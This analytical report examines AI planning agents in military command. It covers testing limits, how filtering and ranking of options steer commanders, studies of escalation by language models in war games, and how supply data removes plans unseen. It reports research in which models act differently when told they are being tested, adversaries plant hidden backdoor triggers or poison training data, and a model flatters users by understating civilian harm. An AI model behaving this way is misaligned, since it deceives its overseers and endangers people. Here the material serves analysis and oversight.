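Armed forces have begun to buy AI agents, which are programs built on a language model. These programs choose their own steps, consult data sources, use other software and may keep a memory. In June 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network, which will continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options. The Pentagon promised "rigorous testing" of the system.

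*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) examines whether current testing methods can support such promises. It reviews 240 documented testing practices and identifies eight assumptions underlying them, all of which agents weaken. For example, testers normally assume that the system in service is the same as the one they tested, but an agent with a memory can change from week to week without any update. Testers also assume they can specify the inputs in advance, but an agent may choose its own sources.

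Tests of a single step can also mislead when each result feeds the next. If each of the 13 steps in the Air Force's framework were right 97 per cent of the time, and a sound plan needed all of them to be right, the plan would be sound in 67 per cent of cases (0.97^13). This calculation assumes that errors are independent, but a later step may catch an earlier mistake or build on it, so testers have to follow the whole chain.

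Richard and colleagues conclude that the evidence does not support broad claims about how such a system will behave in service. Narrower claims are possible if the methods mature, such as that a system stays within a defined kind of mission or that its results vary by a known amount when it repeats a task. Their review did not assess whether people can supervise these systems effectively, a question that requires experiments with human users.

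### The doctrinal tests of a plan

The Marine Corps judges plans by the same five tests as the US Army, according to the Marine Corps Association's *Marine Corps Planning Web*. The experiments covered some of these tests more than others.

| Test | What it asks | Nearest measure in the experiments | What the measure leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suitable | Does the plan accomplish the task and its purpose? | COA-GPT's game score | Points for crossings and kills, none for the purpose |
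| Feasible | Are there enough time, space and resources? | DASH-3's viability rate | Who judged it, and by what method |
| Acceptable | Is the result worth the cost? | COA-GPT's count of friendly losses | How much the commander would sacrifice for the objective |
| Distinguishable | Do the plans differ from each other? | None in DASH or MA-Bench | Everything |
| Complete | Does the plan address all the tasks? | Omissions in MA-Bench | The plan itself, since it covers only mission analysis |

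COA-GPT's instructions required the model to explain why each plan was feasible, acceptable, suitable and distinguishable, which left the model to assess its own plans. Under the instructions, a plan was complete if every friendly unit had an order, a much easier standard to meet than addressing all the tasks.

In Marine Corps University's *COA War Game*, a plan that passes the five tests must then meet a second set of criteria chosen by the commander, such as speed, political considerations or a limit on casualties. Software can apply these criteria only if someone enters them. Otherwise, it uses the weights its designers chose.

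### Ten viable plans with one idea

The rate of viable plans doesn't measure whether the plans are distinguishable, because each plan is judged on its own. The brigade in the earlier example has three days to seize a bridge. Software could give it ten viable plans that all send the tanks down the main road to storm the bridge, and that differ only in which of five start times they use and whether the artillery bombardment is short or long.

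A human staff offers three plans. The brigade could storm the bridge by the main road, cross upstream by boat and attack from behind, or cut the defenders' supply road and force them to withdraw. The boats cannot arrive in time, so only two plans are viable. On the measure used in DASH-3, the software scores 100 per cent and the staff 67 per cent. But the staff's commander can choose between two ways of fighting, while a commander with the software's plans can only adjust the timing and the artillery.

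The difference matters most when something unexpected happens. If the enemy has mined the main road, all ten of the software's plans fail because they all use it. Suppose each idea has a 30 per cent chance of failing for some unforeseen reason, independently of the others. The chance that at least one plan will work is 70 per cent with the software's list, which contains one idea, and 1 − 0.3², or 91 per cent, with the staff's, which contains two.

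A long list of plans can include distinct options. Ohlund gives the example of a bomber that could approach from several directions, each with its own risks and need for refuelling, surveillance and other support. Software could work out all of these approaches while a human team was still working on the first. But the published DASH results do not show how much the plans differed, so it is unclear whether the additional plans gave commanders more distinct options.

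Vidra and colleagues, most of whom work for the software company Anote AI, measured variety in sets of eight simulated enemy plans. On average, only about two of the eight were Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other plan in the set was at least as good on every measure and better on one. A simple random program produced the plans, so the figure is weak evidence about language models. It also measures variety imperfectly, because two almost identical plans can both qualify if one is slightly faster and the other slightly cheaper.

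During development, Vidra and colleagues also found that a setting meant to change how a scenario was framed had no effect on the plans. An officer who tried two framings and got similar plans might have taken the similarity as a sign that the plans were sound.

Designers can ask the software for varied plans, but they have to decide which differences matter. For example, the doctrine excerpts in COA-GPT list six forms of manoeuvre, and a designer could require one plan for each. Someone would still have to check that the software had not written one good plan and five throwaway alternatives.

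## Can whoever lists the options steer the commander's choice?

A planning tool that produces 300 plans for one problem needs a rule for choosing the few that fit on a screen. The rule can put one plan at the top as the recommendation, and the commander may then give that plan more weight than it deserves. The rule can also remove a plan, so that the commander never considers it.

*The Triage Trap* (Talbert, 2026) appeared in January in War on the Rocks, an American online magazine on defence. Talbert, a US Army Reserve officer and data scientist, distinguishes automation bias, in which the commander discounts alternatives shown on the screen, from a triage trap, in which the software drops the alternatives before the commander sees anything.

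Suppose a brigade commander has three days to take a bridge, and the software has two plans, storming it or cutting the defenders' supply road. If it shows both and recommends the assault, a sceptical commander can still compare them and choose the road. But if a rule drops every plan that takes more than 48 hours, and cutting the road takes 60, he sees only the assault. He may be sceptical enough to reject it, but scepticism alone won't reveal the other plan, which he had time to carry out.

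The two effects can be hard to tell apart. Talbert describes an exercise in which software monitoring a hotel's cameras lost a man who left by a side exit in a simple disguise with his head down. The software moved that camera down its list, below others with more confident matches. An analyst found the man by rewinding the footage, but only after another sensor suggested that he had left. The footage was available all along, but without that prompt nobody would have had a reason to look at it.

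### One plan or nothing

Filtering can give a proposer great power even over someone who judges every visible option correctly. Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, modeled this for public spending. In Oregon, school boards needed voter approval for any budget above a legal limit tied to the district's 1916 spending. Where that limit was very low, a board that wanted a large budget could make voters choose between a budget larger than they wanted and one that was far too small. Romer and Rosenthal call the body that makes such an offer the agenda setter.

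The same reasoning applies to a commander deciding how to respond to a border raid. On a scale of force from 0 to 100, he might prefer 40, while inaction would leave the present patrols in place, at 10. If he judges each result only by its distance from 40, inaction and a plan at 70 are equally good to him, since both are 30 points away. When the choice is one plan or nothing, he will therefore accept any plan up to 70. A proposer who wants 60 can get it, but one who wants 100 can get only 70.

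The commander knows what the plan and inaction would each lead to, and he picks the one he prefers without being forced or misled. The proposer has still chosen the result, because the commander never had the chance to pick 40. A longer list doesn't necessarily help him. If the proposer offers plans at 70, 85 and 100, the commander will choose 70 again.

If inaction stands at s, below 40, the highest plan the commander accepts is 40 + (40 − s). The worse inaction looks, the higher the plan the proposer can get him to accept. The proposer has less power if the commander can send the plan back. Suppose that after a rejection he gets a plan at 40 in time with probability q, and otherwise has to settle for inaction at 10. Rejecting then leaves him on average 30 × (1 − q) points from what he wants, so he accepts nothing above 40 + 30 × (1 − q).

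| What the commander can do | Inaction stands at | Highest plan he accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Accept the plan or do nothing | 30 | 50 |
| Accept the plan or do nothing | 10 | 70 |
| Accept the plan or do nothing | 0 | 80 |
| Send it back, with a 50% chance of a plan at 40 in time | 10 | 55 |
| Send it back, with a 90% chance of a plan at 40 in time | 10 | 43 |
| Amend the plan himself | 10 | He changes any plan to 40 |

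The proposer often also estimates what inaction would lead to. If software reports that inaction means 0 when it really means 10, the commander will give uninformed approval to a plan at 80, which is worse by his own standard than doing nothing.

Planning software can draft a new plan in seconds, so it could increase q a great deal. But a commander also needs to test the new plan, and Corbett (2026) writes in *AGAMOTTO* that current command platforms lack the built-in simulation commanders need to explore alternatives during live operations. Corbett, of the US Army Cyber Institute, is developing a tool to provide it. A new plan is also of little use if it has the same slant as the earlier ones. If the software's scoring rule rewards enemy losses, every plan it generates may fall between 65 and 90, even though nobody intended to steer the commander.

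Laboratory evidence suggests that real agenda setters are weaker than the model implies. In experiments with voting groups, Eavey and Miller (1983), in *Bureaucratic Agenda Control*, found that a person with a monopoly over proposals could bargain with the group but could not impose the result he liked best. Eavey (1987), in *Bureaucratic Competition and Agenda Control*, tested whether duplicating the office that makes proposals would be a remedy. The results, from three-person committees, suggest that duplication alone is not enough.

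Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2023) proved in *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* that, under fairly general conditions, an agenda setter who can make one proposal after another gets her favourite outcome wherever she starts. This result applies poorly to a headquarters, because different majorities in a legislature can approve different steps, whereas a single commander would reject any step that took him further from his preferred 40.

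### Anchors, defaults, order and decoys

The agenda model assumes that the commander weighs the visible options accurately. Psychologists have found several ways that presentation changes people's choices, though some findings have held up much better than others.

Anchoring, the pull of a number that people have just seen, is among the most reliable influences on judgment. In 1974 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described an experiment in which people watched a rigged wheel stop at 10 or 65, then estimated the percentage of United Nations members that were African. The median estimate was 25 among people who saw 10 and 45 among those who saw 65. In 2014 the Many Labs project repeated four anchoring questions from a later study with 36 groups of participants, and found effects of about 1.2 to 2.4 standard deviations, larger than in that study. Experience seems to give limited protection.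 In a small experiment by Birte Englich and colleagues (2006), German legal professionals threw loaded dice before sentencing a fictional shoplifter. They gave sentences of about eight months after a high throw and five after a low one.

A default is what happens if nobody objects, such as a plan that goes to subordinate units at noon unless the commander stops it. Jon Jachimowicz and colleagues (2019) combined 58 studies of defaults and found an average effect of 0.68 standard deviations, though the effect varied widely. That average is probably too high, because Maximilian Maier and colleagues (2022) calculated that the tendency to publish only successful experiments could account for most of the average effect of "nudges", a category that includes defaults.

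Order affects choices less when people already know the options. Daniel Ho and Kosuke Imai (2008) studied California elections, which rotate the order of names on the ballot. Being listed first made no detectable difference to major-party candidates in general elections, but gained them one to three percentage points in primaries. Order matters more when a list is too long to read. Raluca Ursu (2018) used data from the travel website Expedia, which had shown some customers hotels in random order. A higher position made people more likely to click on a hotel, but once they had clicked, it did not affect what they booked. If officers behave similarly, the ranking of 300 plans influences their choice mainly by affecting which plans they examine.

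A decoy is an option nobody should want that makes a similar option look better. Suppose an assault takes 24 hours and causes 60 casualties, while cutting the road takes 60 hours and causes 20. Adding a second assault that takes 30 hours and causes 70 casualties makes the first look good, since the first is faster and causes fewer casualties, but it gives the commander no new information about cutting the road. In the original experiments of 1982, such decoys raised the favoured option's share of choices by about nine percentage points on average. Later results were much weaker. Sybil Yang and Michael Lynn (2014) found a reliable effect in only 11 of 91 attempts, and Shane Frederick and colleagues (2014) found that the effect mostly disappeared when people saw pictures or tried the products instead of comparing numbers. A staff's decision matrix is a table of numbers, so a decoy might still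 work there.

There is little military evidence. Valerie Reyna and colleagues (2014) found that 36 US intelligence agents were more swayed than students by whether a problem described the same outcomes as gains or as losses. This suggests that professionals are susceptible too, but the sample was small and the experiment did not involve AI. Kahn and colleagues' 2025 experiment with West Point cadets tested advice on identifying a target, not a choice among plans. Talbert says that confidence scores anchor analysts' decisions, which is plausible given the general findings, but he cites no test with analysts.

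No published experiment appears to have given serving officers the same military plans in different orders, or with different defaults or decoys, though any staff college could run one at little cost. Developers also have not settled how to present the options. *Autonomous generation of different courses of action in mechanized combat operations* (2025) describes software that generates plans during a ground battle, and lists how to group the results for the decision-maker as an open question.

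### Do language models lean towards force?

If a model favours one kind of plan, it could influence every headquarters that uses it. Researchers have looked for this bias by giving language models fictional crises. In most of these studies the model acts as a national leader, so the results are only indirect evidence about software that advises a brigade.

The newest study, Chupilkin's *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (2026), gives reason to be cautious about such tests. Chupilkin asked 20 models to rate from 0 to 100 how willing they were to start a war. He varied five facts, such as the chance of success and the number of civilian victims, and collected 12,800 ratings. The average was 21. When he added one sentence telling the model that it was being tested for alignment with human values, the average fell to 7, and every model gave lower ratings. Google's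 Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview went from 27 to almost zero.

The sentence also changed which facts mattered most. Without it, the chance of success most influenced 17 of the 20 models, but with it, civilian victims most influenced 12. This happened mainly because the models gave less weight to success, while the average weight on civilian victims hardly changed. Chupilkin does not claim that the models were deceiving anyone, and his one-line forecasts of "low" or "high" are much simpler than a real briefing. But a buyer who tests a model openly may see different priorities from those that shape its advice in service.

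Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, ran a much larger test in August. Experts wrote 151 scenarios, and eight models gave about 380,000 answers, each chosen from a fixed list. In the crises that could escalate, models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in between 8 and 23 per cent of answers, depending on the model. Nuclear use alone made up less than 2 per cent for every model. The combined rate depended more on which country the model advised than on who made the model. It averaged 31 per cent for North Korea and 10 per cent for the United States. Jensen and colleagues decline to call this bias, because countries have different nuclear doctrines and no neutral standard exists.

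The answers were also unstable. Each model answered every question five times, and all five answers agreed on only 43 per cent of the escalation questions. On 24 per cent, the same model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A commander who sees one run could therefore mistake a chance answer for a considered recommendation. Language may also affect the answers. Jensen and colleagues cite *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) for the finding that some models recommend a nuclear strike far less often when they reason in Japanese than in English.

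Jensen and colleagues checked their own list of options by adding "None of the above" to a sample of questions. On arms control, where the list had offered only cooperation or refusal, models chose the new answer in 14 of 24 cases, and each time they proposed cooperation with conditions, which the original list had left out. They chose it less often in escalation questions, at 19 per cent.

The wording of a request can also change the results. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) reports simulations about Greenland in which all eight models escalated more when the scenario was framed around coercion, with the overall escalation rate rising from 10.7 to 28.6 per cent. In one of the most aggressive runs, the model told few detectable lies, and the paper warns that a coercive recommendation can be worded in formally legitimate language.

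Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, also found that models' explanations were a poor guide to their actions. In four simulations, they gave six models and groups of MBA students the same briefings and lists of actions. The models stressed stability and cooperation in their reasons, but chose significantly more severe actions from one round to the next. The students also escalated, though moderately. The models matched the students' choices 25 to 54 per cent of the time in the first round and 16 to 33 per cent in the second. Students are a weak substitute for commanders, but few of these studies include any human comparison.

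In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), three models played 21 simulated nuclear crises against each other or against copies of themselves, choosing each turn from 30 actions that ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. No model chose any of the eight concessions, even when it was losing. The mildest action any of them chose was a return to the starting position, which made up 6.9 per cent of choices. The games had winners and losers, which may have discouraged concessions. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its open-ended games and in all of its games with a deadline. Only some scenarios had deadlines, so Payne could not fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the scenario. If a model that avoids concessions drafted a commander's options, the list might not include any.

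Older models gave similar results on targeting. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) ran 90 simulated conflicts with three models. All three chose some civilian targets, but the number varied widely by supplier. One version of Meta's Llama chose an average of 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation, compared with 0.90 for Gemini 2.5.

Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, argue that models' tendency to escalate is easy to control. They adapted a 2024 war game by Rivera and colleagues in which all five models tested had escalated at first. Elbaum and Panter added fewer than 50 words to instructions of about 1,800 words, telling the model to think about de-escalation before acting. The average escalation score fell by 57 per cent. Reducing the randomness of the model's answers cut the score by up to 48 per cent. They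 tested only one small model, and did not measure whether the countries it played still achieved their aims.

Their result helps whoever writes the instructions, but a commander may never see those instructions. Fifty words about resolve might have pushed the score the other way. Together, the studies show leans that vary with the model, the role and the wording, often by more than a commander could guess from one list. They don't show a constant preference for war, since most models rated it low and almost never used nuclear weapons in the largest test.

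### Where a lean could come from

Suppose seven of the ten plans shown to a commander rely on air strikes, although a blockade was also possible. Air strikes may be the best option. If they are not, the preference for them could have at least four causes.

A system's lean toward certain options may come from its training data, for example if the data contains many accounts of battles and few of crises that ended quietly. Jensen and colleagues could not test this because developers do not disclose their training data. The vendor may also have caused the lean through its instructions or scoring rule. A vendor that also makes drones could rank drone strikes highly just because it has better data on its own product.

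An enemy could skew the options a model lists. IAPS describes adversaries corrupting a model's training data or feeding it false sensor readings during operations. They might also plant a hidden behaviour, such as targeting allied forces, that appears only under certain conditions. The model may also have learned the wrong aim in training. IAPS gives the example of software that learns to favour low-value targets because they are easy to confirm. A model that has learned to please its users might understate civilian harm when an accurate figure would complicate the mission.

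All of these could produce the same ten plans, so analysts cannot identify the cause from the list alone. They can narrow it down by changing one thing at a time. If the lean disappears when they withdraw a suspect set of reports, those reports probably caused it. If it disappears under new instructions, the old instructions were probably the cause. A hidden behaviour is harder to find because the test may not include its trigger. Chupilkin's result is a reason to run some tests without announcing them as tests.

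A bias towards one kind of option also takes many cases to detect. Suppose an unbiased planner would recommend the more forceful option 40 per cent of the time, and the software does so 60 per cent of the time. In ten cases, the unbiased planner would recommend it six or more times about one time in six, so six out of ten is weak evidence of bias. In 100 cases, the same planner would almost never recommend it 60 times or more. Software can answer 100 cases in an afternoon, but someone has to establish the 40 per cent baseline, and Jensen and colleagues had no human answers to compare with the software's.

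### How human staffs steer a choice

Human staffs steered commanders long before software did. Henry Kissinger, Richard Nixon's national security adviser, joked in his memoirs that officials would offer a president nuclear war, present policy or surrender. In the agenda model, present policy is the option the officials want, and they list it between the extremes of 100 and 0.

Barack Obama faced a more realistic version of this problem in 2009, according to Bob Woodward's *Obama's Wars*. The military's options for sending more troops to Afghanistan included 85,000, which everyone knew was impossible, and 40,000, which the commanders wanted. Obama complained that he had really been given only one option. After weeks of argument, he chose 30,000 and dictated the terms himself, although the 40,000 figure may still have anchored his choice.

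He could do this partly because he knew what the generals wanted. A commander can likewise expect an air force planner to favour aircraft, and ask someone from another service for a rival plan. With software, the commander may not know who set the scoring rule, and that person may be in another country. On the other hand, he can ask software for ten more plans without causing resentment. A padded list is easier to recognise than a filtered one, because a commander can spot an option that isn't serious, as Obama did with the 85,000 figure, but cannot object to the omission of a plan he has never heard of.

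## How can supply and readiness estimates remove options unseen?

Before briefing the commander, a staff normally drops any plan it judges infeasible, since feasibility is one of the tests that doctrine sets for every plan. Whoever estimates supplies, transport and readiness therefore limits what the commander can choose, often without meaning to.

Suppose a force has 12,000 artillery rounds and requires every plan to have 30 days' supply. A logistics officer or a program forecasts that one plan will use 430 rounds a day. The stock would last 12,000 / 430 = 27.9 days, so the staff drops the plan. If the forecast were 380 rounds a day, the stock would last 31.6 days and the staff would keep the plan. The commander sees only the list of remaining plans, not the forecast or the rule.

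The plan passes at 400 rounds a day or fewer, so a forecast that is 30 rounds too high is enough to remove it. Few people would claim to predict ammunition use in battle that closely. If forecasts are typically wrong by 10 per cent in either direction, the filter removes a plan forecast at 430 even though it has roughly a 24 per cent chance of meeting the rule, and keeps a plan forecast at 380 even though it has about a 30 per cent chance of breaking it.

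The 30-day rule deserves as much scrutiny as the forecast. Thirty days may be a sensible reserve for a long campaign, but an operation that should end in 20 days needs only 8,600 rounds even at the higher rate. Whether to accept the risk of going ahead with less than 30 days' supply is normally the commander's decision. The forecast can also contain a hidden safety margin. If an officer expects to use 380 rounds a day and adds 10 per cent to be careful, the forecast becomes 418 and the plan fails the 30-day rule.

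### Where the numbers come from

One of the two case studies by Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco describes how the US Army supplies its artillery with ammunition. The staff first forecasts what the guns will need from the pace of operations, the planned targets and the enemy's situation. It then collects each unit's logistics status report, or LOGSTAT, which lists stocks, recent use and expected needs for up to 72 hours ahead. It checks those figures by hand, finds out what the depots hold and writes an order. Finally, it plans the deliveries by finding trucks and safe routes and consulting the commanders whose areas the convoys will cross.

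Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco propose adding most of this to Maven, which already holds the current and planned targets. Units would report their stocks digitally, and the software would update a draft order as the guns fired. It would also plan deliveries on a live map of routes and threats. Officers would still review the order and decide when to send it.

The reports are the weak point, and Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco note their reputation for being incomplete and inaccurate. *The Trouble with LOGSTATs* (Barron, 2025) explains why, drawing on the author's experience as an Army major who trains visiting units at Fort Irwin, California, rather than on a survey. A platoon that has no time to count its supplies reports "No change". Some reports never arrive because a headquarters is moving or a network is down. Staffs often add up whatever they receive and pass on the total without checking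 it.

Units also disagree about what the numbers mean. A tank battalion that has just refuelled carries more than 24,000 gallons in its vehicles, and Barron wants units to include that fuel because leaving it out understates how far the battalion can go. Ammunition is harder to report because a figure of 100 per cent is not meaningful until the brigade has defined a full load for each battalion. Many units report amber below 90 per cent and red at 70 per cent. In the example, a force that defines a full load as 12,000 rounds would report red at 8,400, which is still 22 days' supply at 380 rounds a day. A planner who sees only the colour may rule out an operation the force could easily supply.

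Software that gathers these reports faster will also gather their mistakes faster. It could catch some of them, such as a company reporting more fuel than its tanks can hold. It would have more trouble catching an incorrect "No change", because that entry is plausible.

### Maven's supply and readiness data

Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said in September 2026 that his department was working to extend Maven beyond targeting to include the readiness and location of forces, supply chains, budgets, and modelling and simulation, Defense One reported. He also said the war with Iran had revealed a need to plan operations against a 90-day picture of the munitions inventory. His remarks do not establish that Maven can already produce such a picture.

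A 90-day picture would be useful, because a commander who can see only this week's stock may spend missiles he will need more urgently in two months. But it would depend heavily on the forecast. The difference between 380 and 430 rounds a day comes to 4,500 rounds over 90 days, more than a third of the force's stock.

### Missing data about pilots

Missing data can also affect which options look possible. In the earlier example from Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, the planning tool finds two aircraft for a missile strike but has no record of whether the two available pilots are qualified to use the missile.

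The designers would have to decide how the software handles a missing qualification record. If it assumes that pilots without a record are unqualified, the strike disappears from the list, even if both pilots qualified last week. If it assumes they are qualified, the commander may choose a strike that nobody can fly. Suppose each pilot has an 80 per cent chance of being qualified, independently of the other. The strike is then possible 64 per cent of the time, so the first rule would usually remove a real option, and the second would show a false one about a third of the time. The software could instead show the strike with a note to phone the squadron, which would take somebody a few minutes.

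The cautious rule discards more workable strikes as the number of checks grows. A strike may need suitable weapons, aircraft, crews, tankers, fuel, escorts and radio frequencies. If a workable strike has to pass ten independent checks, and bad data makes it fail each one 5 per cent of the time, the software will discard about 40 per cent of workable strikes (1 − 0.95^10).

### The F-35's logistics software

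The F-35 fighter has already had trouble with software of this kind. Its Autonomic Logistics Information System (ALIS) manages maintenance, spare parts, mission planning and training records. Many parts have an electronic record that includes how long the part can remain in service. Under programme policy, an aircraft is clear to fly only if ALIS holds a complete record for every such part.

*Weapon System Sustainment* (2020), a US Government Accountability Office audit for Congress, says that personnel at all five bases visited reported that parts' electronic records were frequently incorrect, corrupt or missing. In those cases, ALIS signalled that the aircraft should stay on the ground, often when mechanics knew that the parts were sound and correctly installed. At one base, 213 of the 263 spare parts delivered in June 2018 came without an electronic record.

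Three bases reported to GAO that they had lost 0.5, 2 and 9 per cent of their possible flying hours to such problems over a year. Two of them said these figures left out some of the system's effect, because squadron leaders sometimes flew aircraft that ALIS had flagged for grounding. At one base they commonly did so with more than 20 faulty or missing records. One commander said he generally had his mechanics fix the data first, but in a war he would fly and accept the risk.

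Squadron leaders could overrule the software because they knew which limit had grounded the aircraft, and a mechanic could inspect the part. A planner in a distant headquarters might receive only the number of aircraft available. GAO did not study how such numbers affected operational plans. But if the system cleared only nine aircraft, a plan that needs ten would fail a feasibility check, and nobody in that headquarters could inspect the tenth.

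Some personnel feared that squadrons used to overriding false alerts would one day ignore a real fault. Staff also kept their own spreadsheets because they did not trust ALIS, which one base estimated took 5,000 to 10,000 hours a year. At all five bases, people had stopped using the ALIS application for tracking training qualifications as intended, and most of the bases relied on older systems. A planning tool that took its pilot data from ALIS would therefore have used the wrong source.

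The Pentagon is replacing ALIS with the Operational Data Integrated Network, or ODIN. The F-35 Joint Program Office installed the first 14 sets of hardware between July 2021 and January 2022. Defense Daily's *Start of F-35 ODIN Software Fielding to Squadrons Delayed Until 2025* reported a delay of about two years for the new software. The move to ODIN was still under way in February 2026, when Lockheed Martin received a $47.6 million order that included work on it, according to Military Aerospace's *Lockheed Martin to handle logistics and mission planning software for F-35 jet* (2026).

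In April 2026 the Pentagon showed GAO that it had set up a way to measure ODIN's performance and its effect on the fleet, almost 12 years after GAO first recommended performance measures for ALIS. This is progress, but it does not mean that the part records are now accurate.

GAO's *F-35 Sustainment* (2026) reports that American F-35s could fly at least one of their assigned missions 44 per cent of the time in fiscal year 2025, down from 67 per cent in 2021. GAO attributes this mainly to problems such as scarce parts and slow repairs, so blaming the logistics software for the decline would be wrong. But parts were scarce partly because the programme had for years underestimated how many the fleet would need. That optimistic forecast, made when the aircraft were new, has since reduced the options of commanders who had no part in making it.

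### Seventy-two hours to plan an air strike

Time can also make a plan infeasible. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco's second case study covers the joint air tasking cycle, which American forces use to plan each day's air missions. The cycle starts 72 hours before the flying day and has four planning stages, some of which overlap.

| Stage | Hours before the flying day | What the staff does | What software would do |
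|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance | 72 to 60 | Turns the commander's aims into a directive | Not covered in the proposal |
| Targets | 60 to 36 | Agrees a ranked list of targets | Keep one current list in place of separate spreadsheets and slides |
| Weapons and aircraft | 48 to 18 | Chooses weapons, then assigns aircraft, crews and tankers | Gather the data for choosing weapons, and draft the assignments |
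| Orders | 18 to 12 | Writes orders with routes, call signs, radio frequencies and refuelling times | Draft the orders, with versions for allies |

The target list closes 36 hours before the flying day. Commanders keep a few aircraft on call for unexpected targets, but not enough for dozens that suddenly become urgent. Adding even one late mission can mean taking an aircraft from another target, moving its tanker and escort, and changing the missions that relied on them. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, one of the study's two authors saw the American commander, General Tommy Franks, repeatedly frustrated by waits of three or four days to hit targets that the staff had already prepared.

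Software could work through those changes quickly and offer the commander several ways to make room. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco estimate that assigning aircraft, including human review, might take a few hours instead of 12 to 18. They do not expect software to choose weapons and plan individual missions reliably, so experienced people would still do that. Nobody has built such a system, but if the estimates are right, a commander could consider strikes that a planner would now dismiss as too late.

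### The German railway plan of August 1914

The best-known dispute over such a limit took place in Berlin on 1 August 1914, when Germany was about to send most of its army west by rail against France. The German ambassador in London had telegraphed that if Germany did not attack France, Britain might keep France out of the war. Kaiser Wilhelm II told Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the general staff, to send the whole army east against Russia instead. Moltke replied that this was impossible because the deployment had taken a year to prepare and changing it would produce a disorganised crowd of armed men without supplies.

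The Kaiser was not persuaded, and answered that Moltke's uncle, who had led Prussia's armies to victory in 1866 and 1870, would have given him a different answer. Late that evening a message from King George V made clear there was no British offer. The Kaiser let the western deployment continue, so nobody found out whether the trains could have gone east.

Hermann von Staabs, a general who had earlier run the general staff's railway section, argued in a 1925 book that the railways could have moved four of Germany's seven western armies to the eastern front by 15 August 1914, leaving three to defend the west. His calculation had some basis, because the main movement to the frontier was not due to begin for several days. Barbara Tuchman made his case famous in *The Guns of August* (1962).

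But Staabs had years to work out a timetable that the railway staff would have had to produce in days. He was also defending the reputation of the railway planners. A single army corps needed about 140 trains, and getting troops to the last station in East Prussia would not have solved the problem of feeding them beyond it. Later in August the Germans did move two corps from the west to the east, so a change of direction was possible on a much smaller scale. Germany could probably have sent a large force east, though later and in worse order than under a prepared plan. The railways probably could not have carried out the Kaiser's literal order to send everything.

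Moltke said "impossible" partly because he did not want to turn his back on a mobilising France, whatever London promised. That was a serious military objection, but it was a judgement about risk that the Kaiser was entitled to weigh himself. A claim about transport was harder for him to dispute.

The general staff had in fact maintained a separate plan for a large eastern deployment until 1913, when Moltke stopped updating it. The railways had not changed, but such a deployment would now have to be improvised. The Kaiser at least knew that he was losing an option and could argue with Moltke about it. The commander in the ammunition example does not know that an option has been removed, and so cannot argue for it.

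### How better estimates can add options

Human planners have good reason to be cautious, because people will ask who made the forecast if a force runs out of ammunition. Nobody finds out when a cautious forecast removes a good plan, because nobody carries out the plan. Experience will therefore teach planners to avoid shortages more effectively than to avoid excessive caution, and a program that learns from their old requests would learn the same caution.

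Comparing forecasts with actual use corrects this, at least for the operations a force carries out. Barron wants staffs to make the comparison every day and to change their planning figures if they are repeatedly wrong. If the guns in the example have used 380 rounds a day for three weeks in similar fighting, a staff has a good reason to replace the forecast of 430, which would return the plan to the list. Barron also recommends letting units use more of their stock before they ask for an emergency delivery, because she thinks years of plentiful supply made leaders uncomfortable with low numbers.

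Lieutenant Colonel Mikhail Jackson, an Army logistics officer, makes a similar argument in The LOGSTAT's *Black on Ammunition, Green on Forecasting*, a podcast episode about an article he wrote. He disputes that "black", the worst rating in a supply report, always means a critical shortage. He cites an exercise in which the 2nd Infantry Division's artillery achieved all its objectives with unconventional forecasting and detailed analysis of its ammunition. One exercise is thin evidence, but the result makes sense because a low stock is enough if the next delivery arrives before it runs out.

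Better transport data could also restore an option for the brigade that dropped its river crossing because the boats were not expected within three days. If a live route map showed that an engineer unit could bring them by another road in 60 hours, the commander would have a second way to fight. Better data can also remove plans that would have failed, which is equally useful but much less noticeable.

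### What a display must show

People can challenge a limit only if the display shows the rejected plan, the limit it failed, and enough information to question both.

| What the display shows | In the ammunition example | What the commander could ask |
|---|---|---|
| The rejected plan and the limit it failed | 27.9 days' supply against a required 30 | Is this the only obstacle? |
| The shortfall in usable units | 900 rounds | Can another force lend us 900? |
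| The estimate, with its range, source and date | 430 a day, probably 390 to 470, from last week's reports | How close was the previous forecast? |
| The value at which the answer changes | 400 a day | Could the guns manage on 400? |
| The rule, and who can waive it | 30 days, set by a named headquarters | Why 30 days for a 20-day operation? |
| Missing data, marked as missing | Two batteries have not reported | Can someone call them now? |

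A commander has no time to read this for every rejected plan, particularly if the software generates hundreds. The Army manual that Barron quotes calls raw numbers with percentages and colours "useless" to a commander unless they come with analysis and a recommendation. A workable compromise is to show him only plans that narrowly failed, such as those that missed a single limit by less than 10 per cent. This would include the ammunition plan, which falls short by 7 per cent.

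A list of near misses will not catch large errors. If a clerk enters 1,200 rounds instead of 12,000, the same plan appears to have less than three days' supply and falls too far short to make the list. Someone on the staff also needs to pick a few of the other rejected plans at random and trace their figures back to the units that reported them.

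## Do officers defer to machine advice in experiments?

The few military experiments on this question give little support to the expectation, held by many lawyers and ethicists, that officers will approve whatever the software recommends. However, they tested it in conditions quite unlike a headquarters. Experiments have also mostly studied whether people accept or reject a recommendation they can see, not what happens when software filters out a plan before the commander sees it. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, Shereshevsky (2026) objects that lawyers and ethicists often assert that officers will defer without giving evidence, and that the claim risks becoming conventional wisdom through repetition. Shereshevsky, a law lecturer at the University of Haifa, helped run one of the military experiments.

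### Aircraft recognition at West Point

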